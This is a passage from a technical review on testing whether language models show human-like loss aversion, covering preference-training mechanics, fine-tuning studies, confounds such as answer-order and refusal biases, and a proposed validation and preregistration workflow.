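
### Two readings of the disagreement

For most of these models, isolated ratings favour gains, choices are close to symmetric, and prices, where researchers have collected them, show the opposite of loss aversion. These three results may not reflect a single attribute. The model might rate a win by drawing on how people write about winning, choose between gambles by calculating, and price a mug from what it has learned about mugs. It would then have no general level of loss aversion, and each measure would predict only answers of its own kind. The shift that Ge and colleagues found when payoff histories replaced stated odds would be another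 example of results that depend on the type of task.

On the other reading, the model has one underlying weighting of gains and losses, and each method distorts it. Marks and Vollberg mention one possible source of distortion, that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in human language. This could raise every rating of a gain without affecting choices. If the model tends to quote fair prices, that could also lower its selling prices.

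This reading can explain away any disagreement by adding a new distortion, so each distortion needs its own evidence. If common positive words inflate the ratings of gains, models should also rate pleasant events that don't involve money as more intense than equally unpleasant ones. If helpfulness lowers selling prices, prices should rise when the model sells on behalf of a client who needs the money.

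The table that Campbell and Fiske proposed for human tests, with several attributes each measured by several methods, could help to decide between the readings. For models, researchers might measure the weight of losses, risk aversion in gambles without losses, and impatience, each through choices, ratings and prices. They would then calculate how the scores correlate across many models:

| Scores compared | One weighting, distorted by each method | No single attribute |
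|---|---|---|
| Weight of losses from choices, weight of losses from ratings | clearly positive | about zero |
| Weight of losses from choices, risk aversion from choices | positive if the method affects both | positive if the method affects both |
| Weight of losses from choices, risk aversion from ratings | lower than the first row | about zero, like the first row |

A study using only gambles would produce the comparison in the second row, but that comparison can't distinguish between the interpretations. To support loss aversion, the first row has to be positive and higher than the third. If the two were equally high, the methods would agree, but probably because they measure general caution.

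Ratings and choices don't appear to put Marks and Vollberg's nine models in the same order of loss aversion. The rank correlation between the models' isolated rating ratios and λ is −0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Without Llama 4 Maverick, whose λ is unreliable, it is −0.07. Correlations matter here because a distortion that affects every model equally changes the averages but not the order, so ratings could favour gains in all nine models and still agree with choices about which model weighs losses most.

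This is slight evidence for the first reading, but eight or nine models are too few to exclude even a fairly strong positive correlation. Most of the λ values are also so close that their order could be largely noise. Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak correlation in people between λ and the gap between selling and buying prices, so a weak correlation in models would not be unusual.

A useful table therefore needs models that clearly differ in how they weigh losses. Steering one model could provide some of that variation. Suppose steered versions of Qwen3-4B had a λ of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 but were equally risk-averse in gambles without losses. If the versions with a higher λ also rated losses as more intense relative to gains, it would be more plausible that the same weighting of losses underlies both measures.

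## Whether an asymmetry comes from pretraining or preference data

A language model that weighs losses more heavily than gains may have learned to do so from its pretraining text or, in post-training, from raters who preferred answers that avoid losses. A developer who wanted to change the weighting would need to know which, since new instructions to raters might do little if it came from pretraining.

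### How comparisons train a model

Preference data consists of comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In the standard method, the developer first uses these records to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, r. The scores should predict the rater's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which earlier turned the value of a gamble into the probability of accepting it. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the rater should prefer answer a with probability σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

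In the next step, optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. If this step works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to:

p(y) × e^(r_y / k)

p(y) is the answer's probability before optimisation, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Now add 10 to every score. The difference r_a − r_b stays the same, so the reward model predicts the same choices. In the optimisation step, every answer gains the same factor of e^(10/k), which cancels because the probabilities still have to sum to 1. The final model is therefore exactly the same. Scores of 3, 1 and −1 have the same effect as scores of 13, 11 and 9, and a negative score doesn't mark a bad answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the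 language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also uses only the difference between two answers.

A loss is defined relative to a reference point, and preference comparisons don't include one. The record "a beat b" is the same whether the rater liked both answers or was disappointed by both.

A rater's loss aversion could still affect the spacing of the scores. Suppose five answers differ in quality by equal steps, from +2 to −2, where zero is what the rater expected. With λ = 2.25, α = 1 and β = 1, the rater values them at 2, 1, 0, −2.25 and −4.5. The rater prefers the best answer to the second best 73% of the time, but the second worst to the worst 90% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices puts the two best answers 1 point apart and the two worst 2.25 points apart. However, a rater with λ = 1 would make the same choices if the worst answer contained a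 dangerous error and really was that much worse, and so would a rater who judged poor answers more consistently than good ones. Distinguishing these raters requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from their choices.

Even if the wider spacing did come from loss aversion, it would not directly show how the model treats gambles for money. It would make the trained model avoid the worst answers more strongly than it seeks the best. With k = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the second-worst answer would end up 9.5 times as probable as the worst, and the best 2.7 times as probable as the second best. Whether "I would take the toss" counts as a good answer depends on which answers raters preferred when the request was about a gamble.

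Comparisons about gambles can reflect a rater's λ because the request specifies which outcomes are losses. For the toss that wins $15 or loses $10, a rater with λ = 2.25 values "accept" at 7.5 − 11.25 = −3.75 relative to "reject". Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change this difference, and the differences across tosses with varied gains and losses determine λ. Preference data could therefore teach a model loss aversion about money if it contained enough such choices.

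### A loss-averse training objective

Some training methods do have a neutral point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO, 2024) uses an objective shaped like the prospect-theory value function. It trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, and compares how much training has changed each answer's probability with a reference point. The developer can weight the two kinds of answer differently. With a weight of 2.25 on undesirable answers and 1 on desirable ones, the training objective would itself be loss averse.

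But the "losses" in that objective are bad answers, not lost money. If "accept" is labeled desirable for every toss with a positive expected value, successful training produces a model that accepts those tosses, whatever weights the objective uses.

Conversely, training with a symmetric objective can produce loss-averse choices. Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train six small models on the lottery choices of an imaginary respondent with α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. On new lotteries, the trained models matched this respondent's choices 84.6% to 92.6% of the time. Because the respondent chose probabilistically, its own value function predicted only 94.7% of the choices.

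### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Post-training can also make a model more cautious even when the training data contain no gambles. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, compared models' willingness to take risks with their ranks on a public safety leaderboard. Models ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but in the two main comparisons the relationship explained only 8% to 9% of the variance.

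They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on 178 questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Each question came with a good answer and a bad one, as in preference data, but they used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers. This method doesn't involve a reward model or any other form of preference learning. The starting model was already an assistant, although the paper calls it the base model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

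The fine-tuned model no longer described itself as risk neutral or risk loving in any of its answers, and it became more cautious in every other task:

| Task | Before | After | Can the model lose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 | no gamble involved |
| Dollars out of 10 put into a gamble | 5.65 | 1.05 | yes |
| Choice among six gambles (1 is safest) | 4.05 | 2.00 | no |
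| Investment in a share index instead of Treasury bonds (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 | yes |

In the second task, each dollar invested has a 33% chance of winning $2.50 and a 67% chance of being lost. The average gain is 0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 = $0.155 per dollar, so a respondent that cared only about expected value would invest all $10. With linear values, a respondent with λ above 0.825/0.67 = 1.23 would invest nothing. But so would a respondent with very slight general caution, such as one that deducts a tenth of the outcomes' standard deviation (about $1.65 per dollar invested) from the average gain. A model might also invest nothing because it misreads the $2.50 as including the original dollar, in which case it would calculate an average loss of 17.5 cents per dollar.

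The third task distinguishes these explanations better. Its options run from a certain $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70, with no losses, so λ has no effect if the reference point is zero. The model still became more cautious. It might have used the certain $28 as its reference point, but loss aversion would then predict a different choice. Relative to $28, the second to fifth options each offer a gain twice as large as the loss, and both amounts grow from one option to the next. If value is linear in dollars, a respondent with λ above 2 would take the $28, and one with λ between 1 and 2 would choose the fifth option. Neither would choose the second, though a respondent for whom extra dollars quickly lose their value might. An average of 2 could also come from a mixture of the first option and riskier ones. Still, the results as a whole support an increase in general caution and give no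 particular reason to suspect loss aversion.

Ouyang and colleagues also told the models what attitude to adopt. With the share index, the original model scored 7.23 when told to be risk loving and 3.56 when told to be risk averse. The fine-tuned model scored 3.92 and 3.61 under the same instructions. In the gamble, the fine-tuned model invested nothing under any instruction. They conclude that the fine-tuning created a caution that prompts can't easily override.

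The model may instead have become worse at following instructions. It invested slightly more in the share index when told to be risk averse (3.61) than when told to be risk neutral (3.43), which persistent caution doesn't explain. Its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, so the fine-tuning changed more than its attitude to risk. A version trained only on harmlessness invested $9.00 in the gamble when told to be risk loving, more than the original model's $8.16, so it is very unlikely to have acquired a caution that resists prompting.

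Training on any one of the three principles alone made the self-descriptions entirely risk averse. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the helpfulness and honesty questions don't contain the word "risk", and they attribute the shift to ethical training itself. But all three versions also learned from a small set of polished assistant answers. Fine-tuning another copy on 178 good answers about grammar or cooking would show whether the ethical content mattered.

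### Following a model through its training

Olmo 3, a family of open models, allows a comparison between stages because its developers have released checkpoints, or saved copies, from several points in post-training. Ge and colleagues gave their three pairs of gambles to checkpoints taken after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They fitted a separate choice consistency for gains and for losses:

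| Olmo 3 7B version | Stage | Stated odds: gains, losses | Payoff histories: gains, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Instruction tuning | 309, 130 | 1.41, 0.01 |
| Conversational | DPO | 320, 142 | 2.86, 0.07 |
| Conversational | Reinforcement learning | 215, 121 | 4.80, 1.29 |
| Reasoning | Instruction tuning | 1,000, 509 | 21.7, 10.6 |
| Reasoning | DPO | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 824 |
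| Reasoning | Reinforcement learning | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 466 |

Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggest that the conversational and reasoning versions differ because of instruction tuning. When the odds were stated, the conversational version's ratio of losses to gains, which they use as a proxy for loss aversion, was 0.42 before DPO and 0.44 after.

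DPO changed the models even though it had no systematic effect. With payoff histories, it raised the reasoning version's consistency for gains from 21.7 to the upper limit of 1,000. The ratio of losses to gains rose from 0.49 to 0.82 in this model but fell from 0.85 to 0.56 in the 32B reasoning model. DPO therefore seems to have made both models more decisive without shifting the asymmetry in a consistent direction, but these ratios are unreliable because some values are at the limit.

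The comparison also provides little evidence about where loss aversion comes from. The ratio is a weak proxy for loss aversion because none of the gambles combined a gain with a loss. The contribution of pretraining is unknown because the comparison included no checkpoint from before instruction tuning. The two 7B versions also aren't independent, since instruction tuning for the conversational version started from the reasoning version's checkpoint.

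Another approach is to swap training data between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the initial values of the parameters that fine-tuning adds. They scored every resulting model on 32 biases. The tests for 30 of these, including loss aversion, came from Malberg and colleagues.

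Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had trained on the same two instruction sets. They conclude that pretraining mainly determines the biases, while instruction data and random seeds modify them.

This is good evidence about the overall pattern of 32 biases, but loss aversion is only one of them. Pretraining could determine most of the pattern while the loss-aversion score followed the instruction data. That score also comes from the test that may count a correct calculation as loss aversion. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the effect of "pretraining" in the main experiment includes these differences, though the two 7B models reduce this concern. Most importantly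 for the question of raters, the experiment swapped instruction data but didn't vary which of two answers a rater preferred.

Some biases barely appeared before fine-tuning. On a test of whether people accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion, OLMo scored 0.00 before its original instruction tuning and 0.53 after. T5 went from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues account for this with the idea of a latent bias, which pretraining creates and fine-tuning reveals. This is plausible, but a score near zero could also mean that the pretrained model didn't understand the task well enough to show a bias.

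Marks and Vollberg found an asymmetry in the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training, though the asymmetry favoured gains. The model's fitted rating was 36.9 for winning £1 and 28.3 (in absolute terms) for losing it, and it rated gains more strongly in 62% of its simulated runs. The model sometimes repeated the amount in the question, but removing these and other suspect answers left the gap almost unchanged, with predicted ratings for £5 of 43 for gains and 33 for losses.

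They call the finding preliminary and conclude that post-training is unlikely to be the only cause of the preference for gains. This conclusion is reasonable for ratings, but the base model's ratings are a poor guide to its λ, because ratings and choices pointed in different directions in the post-trained models. Llama 3.1 70B, the assistant most closely related to the base model, had almost equal ratings for gains and losses. Post-training might have removed the asymmetry, or this smaller model might never have had one. If a base model's training text includes recent web pages, it may also include many answers by earlier assistants, so the model's ratings don't reflect human writing alone.

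### When the instrument changes with the model

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version may not reveal the origin of an asymmetry, because post-training also changes how the model responds to a test. The post-trained model may refuse to answer, while the base model, which only continues text, is more likely to drift off topic. Ouyang and colleagues had to increase their trials from 100 to 500 for one analysis because some models stated a risk level less often after fine-tuning.

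Choice consistency is a less visible problem. Consider a model with λ = 1 and a small fixed leaning towards "reject", c = 0.5 in the earlier logistic model. It is undecided when:

½β(G − L) = c, so G = L + 2c/β

If the base model has β = 0.1, it needs a gain of $20 to risk $10. If post-training raises β to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the model needs only $12.50. A researcher who ignores the leaning will report that post-training reduced λ from 2 to 1.25, though the true λ was 1 throughout. If post-training also increased the leaning, the estimated λ could stay at 2 or rise.

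The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model can differ greatly in consistency. In Wang and colleagues' data, the best-fitting utility function predicted 69.6% of choices for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 93.9% for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 74.9% and 82.7%. A difference between the two versions' coefficients may mostly reflect this gap in fit.

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same unfinished sentence and comparing the probabilities of the same two answers. They should include a few tosses with an obvious answer, to check that the base model follows the task. They should also report λ, β and the fixed leaning for each stage, because a change in λ is convincing only if it remains after allowing for the other two. These steps don't fully solve the problem, because an unfinished sentence is a more natural prompt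 for a base model than for an assistant. Experiments that train several copies of one model differently largely avoid the problem, because researchers can give every copy the same test in the same format.

### An experiment with controlled preference data

To find out whether preference data can create loss aversion, a researcher could give one base model brief instruction tuning that includes no risky choices, so that every later copy can answer the test. The researcher would then train copies of this model on comparisons between "accept" and "reject" for the same gambles, changing only which answer is labeled as preferred. The labels would come from a simulated rater with λ = 2 in one set, λ = 1 in another, and λ = 0.5 (gain-seeking) in a third.

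A fourth set would serve as a control by training general caution, with labels from the respondent described earlier that dislikes spread. This respondent makes the same choices as the rater with λ = 2 between an even-chance mixed gamble and zero, so the training gambles in both sets must include some with no possible loss. Otherwise, their labels would be identical.

Wang and colleagues have run part of this experiment. They trained models on choices by a loss-averse respondent (λ = 2.25), by respondents with different degrees of risk aversion, and by a risk-seeking one. Agreement with the loss-averse respondent was high, but a risk-averse respondent would choose the same option in many lotteries, so this doesn't show that the models learned loss aversion. A stricter analysis would score each trained model only on lotteries where these two respondents disagree. The loss-averse respondent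 also has r = 500. If this is the reference point, a prize of $200 counted as a loss, and the models may have learned something about prizes below $500 that has little to do with losing money.

Their transfer results are encouraging but narrow. On new lotteries with four options, the models trained on the λ = 2.25 choices agreed with the respondent between 71.0% and 78.5% of the time. Random guessing would agree 25% of the time, and the respondent's own value function 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave a questionnaire about everyday risks to models trained with one family of risk-averse and risk-seeking targets. These models differed most on financial risk-taking and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. An attitude learned from lotteries may therefore transfer mainly to decisions that resemble them.

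A second version of the experiment should train on everyday requests and test on gambles, because developers' preference data covers many subjects and probably includes few comparisons between gambles. This version matters more for explaining where loss aversion in ordinary assistants comes from. Suppose a user asks for help with a phone contract. One answer finds a $60 saving but causes a $50 fee, while another does neither. A rater with λ = 1 prefers the first answer, which leaves the user $10 better off, and a rater with λ = 2 prefers the second. The control set would reward predictable costs and careful advice, without trading gains against losses.

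Before the optimisation step, the researcher should check whether the reward model has learned the asymmetry. One way is to score three versions of the same answer: one that saves the user $50, one that makes no difference, and one that costs the user $50. Suppose the scores are 1.2, 0.8 and −0.1. The gain then adds 0.4 and the loss subtracts 0.9, a ratio of 2.25. Adding a constant to every score would not change either difference, and the middle version supplies the neutral point that ordinary comparisons lack. The reward model might also give lower scores to answers containing a word such as "fee" because of its tone, so the researcher should compare the ratio with that of a reward model trained on the λ = 1 set. If the two ratios are equal, the reward model did not learn the asymmetry from the training data, and the language model's choices can't show whether such an asymmetry transfers.

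The experiment should vary the amount of asymmetric data while keeping the total fixed. For example, 10%, 30% or 100% of 10,000 comparisons could come from one of the four sets, and the rest from ordinary data. Five seeds for each combination of set and percentage would require 60 training runs, plus five with ordinary data only. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than measures such as factual knowledge, so a difference between two single runs could be chance, no matter how many answers each model gives.

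If loss aversion transfers to gambles unlike the training material, λ on those gambles should rise with the share of loss-averse data and fall with the share of gain-seeking data, while choices between gambles with no possible loss should stay the same. If those choices also become more cautious, the model has learned general caution from the loss-averse set. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much the results depend on the base model. If λ differed more between the two base models than between the preference sets, this would extend Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion to preference data.

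A positive result would show only that preference data can produce loss aversion. To find out whether it did so in a particular assistant, someone would have to run the same three-answer test on the reward model its developer used, or count in the developer's records how often raters chose avoiding a loss over a slightly larger gain.

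## What a valid test of human-like asymmetry requires

Training dozens of copies of a model on different preference data would be wasted effort if the final test counted a habit of saying "no" as loss aversion. Most of the checks that could prevent this error already exist, but in separate studies. Before combining them, a researcher has to decide what claim the results should support, because "human-like loss aversion" can mean several things.

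### What "human-like" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model shows human-like asymmetry if its average λ matches that of people who answered the same items. But a matching average is weak evidence, because GPT-4o could produce a high λ just by following an abstract in its prompt. People also differ from one another, so a model that refuses an even bet for $6 in every call doesn't reproduce their variation, even if its average matches theirs.

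"Human-like" can also mean that a model's λ responds to the same circumstances as people's. In Zeif and Yechiam's studies, people's λ rose with the stakes and, with one list of lotteries, depended on the order of the losses. A model with λ = 2 at all stakes and in every order would be more stable than people and, in this sense, less like them. A robustness check therefore can't treat every order effect as a failure. If people who see the same list also show the effect, the model resembles them in this respect, though the effect still makes λ harder to estimate.

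The most demanding claim is that the asymmetry has the same cause in models as in people. Suppose people overweight losses because a loss can leave them unable to pay a bill. A model could give the same answers at every stake because it has read enough of them, so matching behaviour can't establish a shared cause. Establishing one requires a theory of the human cause and interventions whose results can be compared with it, such as the preference-data experiment or a change to the model's internal activations that alters only λ. Lin makes a similar distinction between describing a model's behaviour, simulating people and modelling human cognition, and each of these claims needs all the evidence that the weaker ones need.

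### Whether a model has anything to lose

One side of a long-running dispute holds that a system can't be loss-averse if it has nothing to lose, and a model loses nothing when the coin toss goes against it. Lin's review contains a psychometric version of this argument, based on the theory of Borsboom and colleagues (2004) that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and Lin points out that nobody has established that language models have these. Someone who takes the same view of loss aversion would accept λ as a measurement only if the stakes mattered to the system.

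A test can meet the usual statistical criteria and still be open to this objection. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin (a different Lin) and colleagues (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Meta a 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon, with items such as "Product recommendations make my shopping experience more enjoyable." The answers generally met the criteria for convergent and discriminant validity, even though none of the models has ever shopped. Part of this coherence may come from the procedure. Each run began with a random answer to a random question, and the model was shown all the earlier answers before giving each new one, so it may just have followed their pattern.

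The other side replies that λ describes choices, whatever produces them, so a stable pattern of choice is enough to count as loss aversion. If a purchasing agent passes up good deals because each might lose a little money, its owner loses the profit whether or not the agent minds losses. This view implies that a two-line program that doubles every loss before adding up the outcomes is loss averse. A critic can object to that implication, but a defender can accept it because the program would pass up the same deals.

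Much of this disagreement is about words. If people are loss-averse because of what losses do to their lives, a model without stakes can't share that cause, but it could still have a stable asymmetry between losses and gains. An experiment could still test whether λ changes when losses affect what the model is doing. Mikaelson and colleagues included gambles for GPU cores, the processing units that run AI models, but these payoffs existed only in the prompt, so the model couldn't lose anything.

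A closer approximation would give an agent 200 web searches for a long task and offer it coin tosses that add 15 searches or remove 10, so that a loss leaves it with fewer searches for the task. Each search would have to be about equally useful throughout, because an agent that needs 195 searches to finish has good reason to refuse a toss that could leave it with 190, whatever its loss-aversion coefficient λ.

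### Naming the score, and Lin's workflow

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends naming a score after the behaviour it records. A label such as "conscientiousness-analogous" requires an explicit argument about what the model's behaviour has in common with the human trait. Using the human name itself requires evidence that the test measures the same thing in models and humans. By this rule, a λ of 1.5 from coin tosses should be called a "gain–loss choice asymmetry" until further tests justify calling it loss aversion. The rule helps researchers avoid the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

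The workflow applies the dual-validity framework from Lin's review, which combines the psychometric question of what a score means with the question of whether an experimental manipulation changed it. In research on models, one answer is often used to address both questions. When a model refuses a toss after the researcher raises the loss, the refusal is both a measurement of λ and the effect of the larger loss. An unreliable measurement therefore makes the conclusion about the effect unreliable too.

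Lin divides the work into six stages. The researcher defines the claim, builds and validates the test, and only then designs the experiment. While running it, the researcher records the model version, date, settings and complete raw replies. In the analysis, the researcher must not treat repeated calls as separate people, and in the report should claim no more than the evidence supports. With fewer than about five models, for example, the results can't support a claim about language models beyond those tested.

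Comparing a model's average with people's also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same level of the attribute leads to the same answers in both groups. A bias towards answering "no" that only the model has would violate this, because the model would refuse more tosses than people even if λ were 1 in both groups.

### Building the test

The items should be new, because a model may have been trained on the usual answer to a published bet like the one Bini and colleagues used. One could describe a bakery that can rent a stall at a fair, with equal chances of earning $150 or losing $100. The prompt wouldn't mention psychology, and a matching version that names the experiment would be the comparison. Bean and colleagues advise test makers to state what the phenomenon excludes and to sample items from a defined range. Here the phenomenon would exclude arithmetic errors and a general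 reluctance to gamble, and the range would cover the amounts and settings.

The set of gambles needs to include mixed, gain-only and loss-only ones. Gain-only gambles show how consistently the model chooses, and how reluctant it is to gamble, when λ plays no part. Loss-only gambles show whether the model seeks risk, as people often do, when it can only lose. For mixed gambles, Marks and Vollberg drew a loss at random and multiplied it by a number between 0.5 and 3 to set the gain, which is a good method because any λ in that range then produces a switch from refusing to accepting. For the other gambles, they set half of the sure amounts within 20% of the gamble's expected value, where choices are most informative, and kept some easy items to check attention.

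A valid test should present each ratio of gain to loss at several stake sizes, such as $10, $100 and $1,000. For some gambles, it should add a constant that raises every outcome above zero, without presenting that money as already in hand. It should also reverse the default for half of the items. Instead of offering the model a coin toss, these prompts would describe it as already holding a ticket for one and ask whether it would give the ticket up, so that "no" means gambling.

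This reversed version needs careful wording. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. The models underbid by 2.67 on average. When the prompt gave them an initial amount and described outcomes as losses from it, the shortfall grew to 3.44. The paper notes that simple loss aversion predicts the opposite. But the prompt also told the models to think carefully about what they might lose, and that instruction alone may have made them more cautious.

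Answer order and labels should both vary independently of the default. The test also needs many wordings, although wording may hardly affect some current models. Mikaelson and colleagues worded a choice between sure tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average in 37 ways. When the most deviant fifth of the wordings was excluded, the sure amount at which the model switched varied by 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and by almost nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Offering the sure amounts together instead of in separate prompts moved Opus 5's switching point by 1.46 tokens. (A larger number on the paper's measure means less stability, although its text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four.) None of these choices involved a loss, so the other three models may be less steady on mixed gambles.

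The researcher should treat refusals as an outcome and report their rate in each condition before reporting any λ. The test also needs a second method, such as asking for the smallest gain that would make a risk of losing $10 acceptable. The researcher has to choose this method beforehand, because a model can give more weight to gains when it rates outcomes separately and to losses when it rates them together.

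Unreliable scores limit how strongly the two methods can correlate. As Lin explains, a score with a reliability of 0.40 can't be expected to correlate above √0.40 ≈ 0.63 even with a perfectly reliable measure. If both methods had a reliability of 0.40, the limit would be 0.40, so a low correlation wouldn't show that they measure different attributes.

Finally, people should answer the same items. Nobody can answer thousands of them, but each person can answer a random selection.

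### Five simulated respondents

As a benchmark, *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* gives the share of gambles that an expected-value maximiser would accept, which is 65% for mixed gambles, 75% for those with only gains and 25% for those with only losses. The same share can be calculated for a loss-averse respondent and for others that merely resemble one. On the study's thirty mixed gambles, a respondent with λ = 2 that always took the option it valued more would gamble 25% of the time. A loss-neutral respondent that leans towards "no" (β = 0.4, c = 1) would gamble 53% of the time, and a respondent that always picks the first answer would do so 50% of the time, averaged over both answer orders, so the acceptance rate alone hardly distinguishes these two.

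Varying the conditions gives a better test. Each number in the table below is an apparent λ, the gain the respondent requires divided by the possible loss. The reciter has learned from textbooks that people require a gain of about twice the loss. It gives this answer when it recognises the experiment and otherwise calculates expected value. The answer option "No" is listed first unless the table gives the other order.

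| Condition | Loss averse (λ = 2) | Expected-value maximiser | Leans towards "no" | Picks the first answer | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, $10 loss | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | refuses every toss | 1 |
| New wording, $100 loss | 2 | 1 | 1.05 | refuses every toss | 1 |
| $100 for certain, or $115/$90 | gambles | gambles | undecided | takes the $100 | gambles |
| Holds the toss and may give it up, $10 loss | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | keeps every toss | 1 |
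| "Yes" comes first, $10 loss | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | accepts every toss | 1 |
| Prompt names the experiment, $10 loss | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | refuses every toss | 2 |

The 0.5 arises because "no" now means keeping the toss. The respondent that leans towards "no" keeps the toss as long as 0.2(G − L) is above −1, so when the possible loss is $10, it keeps any toss with a possible gain above $5. The loss-averse respondent still requires a possible gain of $20, provided that it compares each outcome with having neither won nor lost.

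Each pair of respondents differs in at least one condition:

| | Expected-value maximiser | Leans towards "no" | Picks the first answer | Reciter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | $10 loss | holding the toss, or $100 loss | "yes" first | new wording, unless the reciter recognises the test |
| Expected-value maximiser | | holding the toss, or $10 loss | "yes" first | naming the experiment |
| Leans towards "no" | | | "yes" first | holding the toss |
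| Picks the first answer | | | | "yes" first |

The choice between $100 and the gamble for $115 or $90 distinguishes the respondent that dislikes spread from the loss-averse one, because their answers would match in every other row. It isn't needed for any of the earlier pairs.

The reversed default can mislead if the respondent starts to regard the toss as its own. Giving it up then means losing a possible gain of G and avoiding a possible loss of L. With λ = 2, the respondent gives up the toss only if L is more than 2G, so it keeps a toss that risks $10 to gain just $5. Its apparent λ falls from 2 under the original default to 0.5, much like that of the respondent that leans towards "no". A researcher who took the geometric mean of the two results would get 1 and conclude that there was no loss aversion. Raising the stakes would let the researcher distinguish the two respondents. At a $100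 loss, the loss-averse respondent still scores 2 and 0.5, while the one that leans towards "no" scores 1.05 and 0.95. A valid test therefore needs to report each default separately, at more than one stake.

The hardest respondents to tell apart are the loss-averse one and a reciter that recognises every new item, because both would score 2 in all the same places. Comparing the model with people could help. On a balanced list at $6, people's ratio is well below the textbook value of two, so a model that gives two at every stake is closer to the textbook than people are. That would count against human-likeness but wouldn't prove recitation, because the simulated loss-averse respondent also scores 2 at every stake. Choices in a task that doesn't look like an experiment, such as managing a budget, would be better evidence.

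### Recovering known answers

Real models may combine several of these habits, so the analysis has to estimate them together. *Sparks of Rationality* fitted one constant alongside λ. A fuller version for the mixed gambles would be:

z = β(½G − ½λL) − h − c·d − p·o

A larger z makes the model more likely to gamble. The term h is a reluctance to gamble that doesn't depend on the wording, c is a leaning towards "no", and p is a leaning towards the first answer. The researcher sets d to 1 when "no" means turning the toss down and to −1 when "no" means keeping it. The value of o is 1 when the answer that avoids the toss comes first and −1 when it comes second. The model needs separate terms for h and c because reversing the default reverses only the effect of c. If a language model's λ is 1 but its training made it wary of gambling, it would give the toss up as readily as it would decline it.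 Only its answers at other stakes, or to gambles without losses, would show that λ is 1.

A recovery test checks whether the planned items can separate these quantities. Before paying for any model calls, the researcher simulates answers from a respondent with known values, fits the formula to them, and checks whether the fit recovers those values. Suppose every toss has a $10 loss and β is 0.4. Raising λ by 0.5 then lowers z by 1, as does raising h by 1, so no number of answers can distinguish the two changes. If half of the tosses have a $5 loss and half a $15 loss, about 400 answers near the switching point give λ a standard error of 0.1, provided that β is known and the other leanings are zero. With losses of $2 and $18, about 160 answers are enough.

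The simulation should include all five respondents, each perhaps a thousand times. A good analysis nearly always detects the respondent with λ = 2 and rarely mistakes another for it. Marks and Vollberg instead resampled answers from an earlier dataset to check that 30 simulated participants per model would give precise estimates. That check is worthwhile, but it can't reveal bias, because if a model leans towards "no", its resampled answers will too.

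The test could also help interpret published estimates. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports a λ of 1.54 for a Qwen model. At a $10 loss, a loss-neutral respondent that leans towards "no" would score about the same.

### Deciding before seeing the answers

Model calls cost little, so a researcher can try many prompts and report only the one that worked. Lin therefore recommends preregistering the main comparisons, the analysis and a stopping rule, and disclosing abandoned prompts. The stopping rule can be based on precision. For example, the researcher might add wordings until the 95% interval for λ is narrower than 0.2, whatever the estimate is.

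One possible rule is to treat any λ between 0.83 (1/1.2) and 1.2 as practically symmetric, which allows the same imbalance in each direction. If the whole interval for λ lies above 1.2 at two or more stake sizes and in both answer orders, the model has a gain–loss choice asymmetry. Calling it loss aversion would also require that the model gamble more when adding a constant to the payoffs removes the losses, and that the second method point in the same direction. If the whole interval lies between 0.83 and 1.2, the model is practically symmetric. Any other result is inconclusive.

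The limit of 1.2 is a judgment, but some limit is necessary because even a negligible asymmetry can be statistically significant and a neutral model can score slightly above 1. The rule requires every condition to hold, so each can be tested at the ordinary 5% level. A stricter level, such as one set by the Holm correction that Lin suggests, is necessary when passing any one of several tests would be enough.

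A study should call a model's loss aversion human-like only if the model's λ is within a stated margin of people's, perhaps 0.2, at each stake size. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, since a small sample of people would produce that result for almost any model.

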